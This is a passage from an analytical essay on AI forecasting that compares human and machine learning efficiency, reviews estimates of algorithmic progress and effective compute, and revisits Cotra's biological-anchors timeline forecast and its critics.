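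Another approach is to have the model write more text for itself. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes in three steps. A program first finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. A model then learns to write one document of a pair from the other. Finally, the model writes new documents from documents across the whole collection, and these go into the training data. This helps because ordinary training treats each document separately and ignores what related documents have in common.

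The method beat simply repeating the text on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters. According to the LessWrong essay, it improved question answering by up to about 60 percent as much as 20 times as much real text would have. The first extra data helps more than the last, so this amounts to less than a 12-fold saving in data. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the pairs and write the documents.

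Some researchers have tried to give models useful assumptions before they see any language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on grids of cells in which every cell changes according to its neighbours, under a rule that differs from one sequence to the next. To predict what happens next, a model has to work out the rule from the sequence so far. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6 percent and made that training up to 1.6 times faster. It also helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

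Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that much of this gain depended on a weak baseline. They reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement, then changed the scale of the random numbers used as the starting values for the model's word representations. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9 percent, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. With well-chosen settings, the extra training still helped models that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not those that saw a billion. With equal computation, rereading real text always lowered the loss at least as much as the extra training did.

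So more computation can reduce the data needed, but so far only by a factor of about 5 to 20. Kim and colleagues also found that their recipes improve with more data at almost the same rate as the usual one, so they expect the saving to stay about the same at larger scales. We can use these results to calculate what a person's efficiency would require. At 200 million tokens, the usual recipe's loss is 1.88 above the floor of 1.89. The best recipe reduces that gap to 1.28. Matching the usual recipe trained on 200,000 times as much data would require reducing the gap to 0.11.

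### Is there an undiscovered algorithm?

Multiplying the 12.9 from *q0* by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla calculation gives about 110. That is too high, because the models in *q0* were already hundreds of times larger than the compute-optimal size for their data. Even a 110-fold improvement would leave a gap of 1,800-fold in words. But by Patel's estimate of everything a person senses, the original gap is only 400-fold, and the same improvement would reduce it to less than fourfold. Whether known methods are enough therefore depends heavily on how much a child learns from experience other than words, which the evidence from blind people doesn't settle.

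The evidence that models are missing something is stronger when they learn a new skill, because the model, like a person, already knows a great deal and gets feedback on its own attempts. If it needs a hundred to a few thousand times as many attempts as a person, the 17.5-fold saving that Kim and colleagues found would still leave it needing 6 to a few hundred times as many. They measured text rather than attempts, so this is only a rough guide.

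A better learning rule than gradient descent probably doesn't explain why people need less data. The LessWrong essay argues that the brain's learning rule has to work with slow, noisy cells that can signal only to their neighbours, and that a rule designed for those conditions is unlikely to beat backpropagation on a GPU. The rules neuroscientists have proposed don't match backpropagation on large models. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because nobody knows which rule the brain uses.

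The essay predicts that the answer will be a combination of familiar parts, such as world models, replay and a way to keep learning after training. Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm. The two views are closer than they sound, since both hold that model-based learning is central and that nobody has yet made it work for the world in general. One commenter compared this to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its ingredients existed for years before anyone combined them properly.

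I think the evidence favours a missing method over a shortage of parameters or computation alone, but it doesn't show whether the method will look new. An experiment could show this by giving a general learning system about as much varied experience as a 16-year-old has had, allowing it as much computation as it could use, and testing whether it then learned to drive in 20 hours.

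## How much computation does a given ability cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

Even if an experiment with unlimited computation showed that a machine can learn to drive like a teenager, training it might still be too expensive for anyone. The cost depends on algorithmic efficiency, which for training means how few FLOP a method needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If last year's method took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and this year's takes 3 × 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

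Forecasters combine better methods and bigger computers in one number, effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a company's largest training run in 2023 used 10^25 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a run two years later would use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, training an equally good model with 2023 methods would take nine times as much, or 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is the later run's effective compute. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, effective compute would be 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the yearly efficiency gain, and published estimates of that gain range from less than 2 to about 60 times.

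### Four ways to measure it

The most direct way to measure the fall in computation is to train old and new networks to the same score and count the FLOP each needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could be trained to the same score with 44 times less computation, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as many FLOP per pass.

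Even this simple measurement depends on an arbitrary choice about how long to train AlexNet. It trained for 90 passes through the data but had almost reached its final score after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Retraining large language models this way would cost too much, so researchers fit formulas to published results instead. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modified a scaling law like the Chinchilla law so that each parameter and token counts for a little more every year. The best fit implied that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

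That estimate covers only pretraining and measures performance by how well a model predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure closer to what people use models for. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability grows. They then related capability to computation:

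capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a tenfold increase in computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing large and small models from the same family, which share most of their methods, gives an estimate of k. If capability at a fixed amount of computation rises by g a year, the yearly efficiency gain is 10^(g/k). With made-up values of 0.4 for g and 0.5 for k, the gain is about 6. If k is 0.25 instead, it is about 40. The result is therefore very sensitive to errors in k, and the main estimate of k is based on only 12 Llama models.

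Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, used fewer assumptions in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks and measured how fast the record for the least computation used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

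| Estimate | What became cheaper | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 1.6 times if AlexNet had stopped early |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8 to 6 times, or 1.5 to 64 with later data |
| Ho and colleagues | A given place on the capability scale | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher | Scores that another model had already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around an overall guess of 20 |

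### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference depends on the task chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports later research that found the apparent speed of progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on the AlexNet result, but AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019. Even within computer vision, a 2022 study used in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* found a faster rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude or about 2.5-fold a year.

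Scher's estimate is higher mostly because it measures catching up, meaning how fast the computation needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Forecasters of the first AGI want to know how much improved methods help at the frontier, where no model has the ability yet. Catching up is easier because developers can distill the leading model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training computation. The 3 percent leaves out the larger model's own training, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed.

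The frontier rate is much harder to measure because we would need to know what a 2012 method could do with a 2026 budget, and nobody has spent that much on testing one.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, doubted that Scher's method was reliable. Its estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given score was falling ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The 30,000-fold figure comes from a series that began with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less, although methods had not improved tenfold in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one other large model, the average estimate dropped to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that threefold a year was too low for catching up. For one particular score,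 he expected the computation needed to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, while Scher expected 20-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about the result.

Developers also differ in how much computation they need at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much as another for the same ability. The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

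Anson Ho, who led both formula-based studies, takes this criticism seriously in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He also gives a good reason to doubt that guess. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two models' designs don't look very different.

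### Better data

Part of the answer may be that these estimates count better data as better algorithms. Beren Millidge made this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by experts or other models. Millidge argued from experience and offered little detailed evidence.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. At 10^19 FLOP, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest text as with the 2019 text, while the newest recipe gave only a 3.7-fold gain.

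These two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the newest text and recipe together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so the improvements partly overlap. The test also favours better data over better recipes. Patel and Han used fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Patel and Han think better recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a test with small models can't measure.

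The source of the gains matters for forecasting because gains from better data and gains from better architectures may run out at different times. Most of the newer training datasets are better selections from the same scrapes of the web, and developers can only improve a selection so far. If synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute for new text, progress from data could slow even while researchers keep inventing better architectures.

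### Gains that depend on scale

The other explanation for the high estimates is that some improvements save more when the training run is bigger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the components together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

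They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of language network, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The scaling laws of the two networks explain why the gap widens. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^-0.08 for the old method and C^-0.10 for the new one, where C is the amount of computation. (These exponents are only for illustration.) To match a run of the new method, the old one needs computation proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

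gain ∝ C^1.25 ÷ C = C^0.25

A run 10,000 times larger then has a gain 10 times larger, although nobody has improved the method in the meantime.

Extending their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 discovery that developers had been making large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. This mistake also wasted more computation at larger scales. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total.

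The measured rate of progress depends on which older method we compare with. In a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, simply because the runs get bigger. The same models remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout, so that comparison shows no improvement over time.

This study's weak point is its extrapolation. The largest network had 29 million parameters, and the curves have to hold for about five more orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure of 352 a lot, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Scale-dependence also can't explain everything, since Ho points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation. The general finding is still more certain than the exact numbers, because the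 gap between the two networks was already growing within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested.

### What the progress consists of

Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that the core learning method has improved much less than people think. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures, optimisers and similar changes have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering that gets more out of particular chips. The engineering gains are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

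This conflicts with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better methods were raising efficiency about fourfold a year. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then writes better software to keep them busy, it may record the fix as algorithmic progress while also counting the new chips in full. Amodei may have meant only that the current rate is fourfold, and he knows far more about training models than Byrnes, who admits he has no experience of it.

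As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open program for training a chatbot. In early 2026, it matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes splits this as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

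He chose the last three factors to fit the total, so the split shows only that his account is possible. If it is right, the method and the data together reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured on small models.

Byrnes leaves some of the most important changes out of his count, including training models on human feedback and training them to reason at length before they answer, because he doesn't think they can be measured as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that they can be, since a small model with this training matches a much larger one without it. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models improves results on some benchmarks as much as using about ten times more computation in training would. The commenter's point is fair, but a reasoning model uses much more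 computation to answer each question, which offsets part of the saving.

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Much of this comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After another group of researchers adjusted for both, the remaining fall was about threefold a year, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation.

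### Training runs and human lifetimes

Neither GPT-4's nor Grok 4's developer has published how much computation it used. Outside estimates are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023, and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, from 2025. We can compare these with the lifetime compute of a person:

| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
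| 10^23 (Cannell) | 200 times as much | 5,000 times as much |
| 10^24 (central figure) | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10^26 (top of Carlsmith's range) | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 2 × 10^30 (a deep network for every neuron) | 1/100,000 as much | 1/4,000 as much |

Developers have already used more computation on one model than a brain performs in growing up, unless single neurons perform far more computation than Carlsmith allows. Yet models still learn new skills less efficiently than people do, so that much computation is evidently not enough with present methods, at least for skills like driving.

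The 500-fold difference doesn't mean the brain's methods are 500 times better, because Grok 4 learned about far more subjects than any person, and we don't know how much computation it would take to train a model on only what one person knows. Both figures also leave out the computation used to search for each design.

The comparison changes if we divide by the number of words. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years, during which a person meets 200 million words, or 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 5 trillion parameters would use 3 × 10^13 FLOP per token. On these figures, the brain uses about 100 times as much computation per word as the model, and the gap is larger if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Most of the brain's computation is for seeing, moving and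 other activities, so this ratio doesn't measure the computation it uses for language. Still, people could be learning from little data partly because they use a lot of computation on it.

### Could one gaming GPU be enough?

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, different from language models, that could be trained from scratch to AGI with very little computation. He has guessed that "one consumer gaming GPU" would be enough. He bases this mainly on his low estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

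A card that performs 10^14 FLOP/s would take 32 years to perform 10^23 FLOP, the lifetime compute implied by Byrnes's upper bound for the brain. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range it would take three years, and at the central figure more than 300. So the guess is plausible on computation alone if the brain's figure is low or the training can run for decades or longer. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site, by contrast, could perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten minutes at its peak 16-bit speed, provided the training could be split across all its chips.

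Memory is a bigger problem for the single card. The brain's synapses may store about 60 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes's AGI would therefore have to work with thousands of times fewer stored values than a brain, or constantly fetch data from slower storage.

The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency disagrees with Byrnes more directly, arguing that most ways to make machines learn from less data need more computation than today's leading models use. The data-saving methods that have worked so far are consistent with this claim. If the brain's advantage comes from the same sources, an AI that learns like a person will need a data centre.

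But all of those methods start from language models, which Byrnes doesn't expect to lead to AGI, so they are weak evidence about how much computation an undiscovered algorithm would need. Not knowing the algorithm is also a reason to doubt a guess as precise as one GPU, especially for the first such algorithm that researchers find.

### How far could software still improve?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over AI research. Better AI would find better software, which would make the AI better still. If each round came faster than the last, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly without any new chips. This could go far only if there are software methods far more efficient than today's.

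We can use the brain to estimate roughly how much further better algorithms could reduce the computation needed to train AGI. If AGI took a run the size of Grok 4's with present methods, and a method as good as the brain's needed 10^24 FLOP, matching the brain would reduce the computation 500-fold. Carlsmith's range puts the reduction anywhere from 5-fold to 50,000-fold. If AGI would take a much larger run than Grok 4's, the possible reduction is correspondingly larger. Algorithms could also improve beyond the brain's, because its cells limit how it can learn.

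A 500-fold gain would take less than three years at Ho's guess of tenfold a year, almost six years at threefold a year, and 13 years at the 1.6-fold a year seen in small models.

Automated researchers might improve algorithms faster, but scale-dependence could limit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the training computation. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then eventually stop. Finding good ideas may also require bigger runs. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test.

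The same history also allows a reading more favorable to fast progress. Past researchers had growing budgets, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at scale and little reason to look for ones that made the most of a fixed budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependence can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. Ho thinks it makes an explosion less likely, but still puts the chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent.

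AI already contributes to this kind of research. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, looked at public speed records for training a small language model and a small image classifier. Language models helped set some recent records, but progress has not clearly sped up on either task. METR found this puzzling because a team had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried.

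## What happened when forecasters used the brain as a yardstick?

The biggest mistake in Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best-known one based on the brain, was its estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who compared the brain with the retina, made a different mistake in 1988 when he predicted human-level AI by 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and worked out when computers would be that fast. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, reports that computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

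Moravec's bigger mistake was to estimate only the computation needed to run a mind and leave out the computation needed to train one. His low figure for the brain doesn't fully explain why his forecast failed. If he had used 10^15 and assumed that speeds doubled every 18 months, he would have predicted 2020, and there was no human-level AI then either.

### Cotra's calculation

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) centres its forecast on training, estimating the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a transformative AI. Cotra posted it publicly as a draft and asked people not to spread it widely in simplified forms, such as single charts on social media, because it might contain errors and its conclusions didn't yet represent the view of her employer, Open Philanthropy.

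The calculation compares how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI using the methods of 2020 with how much effective compute a project could afford in each later year. To estimate the first, Cotra used six "anchors", each based on a different idea of how much computation it took to produce a human brain or would take to train an equivalent.

Three of the anchors assume a neural network that computes about as much as a brain. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it to 10^16, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. At about 10 FLOP/s per parameter, the network has 10^15 parameters. She then used scaling laws to estimate the cost of training it:

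training FLOP ≈ 10^30 × H

H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For someone playing a slot machine, that might be a second. For someone starting a company, it might be years. Nobody knows what H should be for a transformative AI, so Cotra used three ranges. Epoch AI summarises all six anchors as follows:

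| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
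| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. (Alexander's review gives the short horizon 20 percent and the long horizon 15.)

The lifetime figure is far above the usual 10^24 FLOP for lifetime compute. Cotra raised it partly because machines usually fall short of nature, and partly because a requirement as low as 10^24 FLOP would imply that AI companies had nearly reached a hugely profitable technology without noticing. The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through short genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. It assumes a long horizon because a genome can be judged only after an animal has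 lived with the brain it built.

To estimate what a project could afford, Cotra assumed that:

- a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price would halve every 2.5 years
- the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor

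We can check roughly what this implies for 2052. One percent of US GDP would be about $500 billion after 32 years of 3 percent growth, and a dollar would buy 7 × 10^20 FLOP:

5 × 10^11 dollars × 7 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar = 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP

For the medium horizon, Cotra capped the savings from better algorithms at a factor of about 1,000, which brings effective compute to 3.5 × 10^35 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the median requirement across all the anchors as 10^35 FLOP, so effective compute crosses the requirement at around that time.

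The full model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that her overall view in 2020 was close to this, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. The model estimates only when someone could afford to train such an AI. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn guesses that building it and putting it to work could take up to four more years.

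### Do matching totals tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and computers use energy in very different ways, so we don't expect the totals to match. He argued that they probably use computation in very different ways too, and that we're tempted to match those totals only because we understand less about how either would use it. He concluded that we can't date AGI by comparing two uses of computation that we don't understand.

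Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more watts and there were no better measure. AI has improved fairly steadily with more computation, and more power is useful mainly because it allows more computation. This is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the same number of FLOP as a brain.

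Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a weaker use of the method. Suppose a crude way of training transformative AI would work with 10^35 FLOP. Once a company can afford that much, it can use the crude way if nobody has found a cheaper one. The date when a company can first afford it is therefore a loose upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, even if the first such system is nothing like a brain.

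Yudkowsky answered that the crude way might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The evidence since then is mostly against him on this. In 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and found that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. This is an imperfect test, because developers have also changed how they train models, and nobody has trained one with anything like 10^35 FLOP.

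If transformative AI arrived in 2030, Karnofsky's upper bound would still be correct, but the early arrival would count against Cotra's forecast. She had considered reasons why her dates might be too late or too early and decided to treat them as a central estimate. She gave transformative AI about an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030.

Yudkowsky's most useful criticism was about algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. In that case, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using 50 times as much computation, which seemed absurd to him.

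Paul Christiano replied with figures from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but the 1995 program could not have reached the 2015 standard with any practical amount of computation. A rate of progress measured on an old task can therefore greatly understate progress on a new one, as Gundlach and colleagues later found with language networks. Cotra had based her rate mainly on an old task, matching AlexNet's performance.

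### Which numbers were wrong?

Alexander bases his 2026 retrospective on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox compared the assumptions in a later model by Tom Davidson with measurements by Epoch AI. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, and most of Crox's criticisms apply to both models.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and chip prices, though they left out the trend toward longer training runs. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is threefold. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

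Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She assumed slower progress than the 1.7-fold a year in the AlexNet study because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet measure progress toward transformative AI. Her assumption was reasonable at the time, but it moved her estimate further from the rate Epoch AI later measured, which is itself uncertain.

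The figure of 3.6 is doubtful. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's measured growth in physical computation, so one of the two may be a slip. Crox himself reported that Davidson's model had effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, against about 12-fold in reality. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5:

1.32 (algorithms) × 1.32 (cheaper computation) × 1.41 (spending) ≈ 2.5

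GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which is 12 orders of magnitude less than 10^35. We can test the figures by calculating how long each would take to cover that gap.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Crox, for Davidson's model) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander, for both models) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander, measured) | 12 | 2032 |
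| 12-fold (Crox, measured) | 11 | 2031 |

Growth of 2.5-fold gives nearly Cotra's date, while growth of 3.6-fold gives a date ten years too early. If 2.5 is right, growth in physical computation accounts for more of the error than Alexander suggests. Cotra assumed that physical computation would grow 1.9-fold a year after 2025, while Crox's figures imply about fourfold. That error is nearly as large as the one on algorithms, though Cotra did expect much faster growth in spending up to 2025.

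### Did the anchors matter?

Alexander also concludes that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The choice does make little difference among the middle anchors. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, so replacing the genome anchor with the medium horizon adds about four years. At 10.7-fold growth, it adds about a year and a half.

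It isn't true of the requirement in general. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 33 years to cover at the slower rate and 13 years at the faster one.

Crox's calculation shows how much the compute requirement can matter. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but Crox also lowered that requirement. He guessed that late-2024 models could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Using Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it would take to automate the rest, he cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

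The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030. So changing the estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which the anchors were supposed to supply, moved the date at least as much as changing the growth rates did. Crox's replacement for the anchors is also a guess, and he admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground in evidence.

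Before the retrospective, it was easy to miss how much algorithmic progress mattered. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed Cotra's spreadsheet so that algorithmic progress doubled every 18 months, but he also slowed the fall in chip prices, cut maximum spending to a tenth and made several smaller changes. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Changing one number at a time would have shown that some changes moved the date earlier and others moved it later. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, came closer by predicting faster algorithmic progress. He also criticised Cotra for using single values where she should have used ranges.

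With this many adjustable numbers, people can also get the date they already believe in. Kokotajlo recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the intuition came first, while Kokotajlo said using the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky had also cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that people always predict AI is thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. The match is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify an error in the calculation.

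### What can we check so far?

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected. An exact measurement of the brain's energy or data efficiency wouldn't have fixed that, and none of the corrections to the growth rates involved the brain's 20 watts or the number of words a child hears.

We still can't say that the rest of the forecast was right. Alexander says the corrected date of 2030 matches "the current vibes", but that only compares one forecast with other forecasts. People don't agree that human-level AI exists, so nobody knows how much computation it takes, and 2052 is still a long way off.

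The lifetime anchor, the lowest, is the only one that training runs have plausibly passed. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to 243 times as much compute in 2020, or 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is 12 times the anchor's median, yet Grok 4 didn't transform the world. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the same run was equivalent to only 2 × 10^27 FLOP and hadn't reached the anchor. Even this test therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra got wrong.

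Alexander thinks we can rule out the shortest horizons too, because METR finds that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. Developers train language models largely on predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost immediately, yet these models can now do work that takes a person hours. If anything, this suggests that long tasks don't always need long horizons in training. The short-horizon anchor also requires about 10^32 FLOP, nearly a thousand times Grok 4's effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would reach it in about 2028.

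## Which efficiency matters for which forecast?

Cotra put most of her effort into the brain, but her forecast went wrong mainly over algorithms. A forecaster can find out in advance which number deserves the most work, in four steps:

1. State the event. "Human-level AI" is too vague to date, but "an AI that can do a tax accountant's job for less than an accountant's wage" is not.
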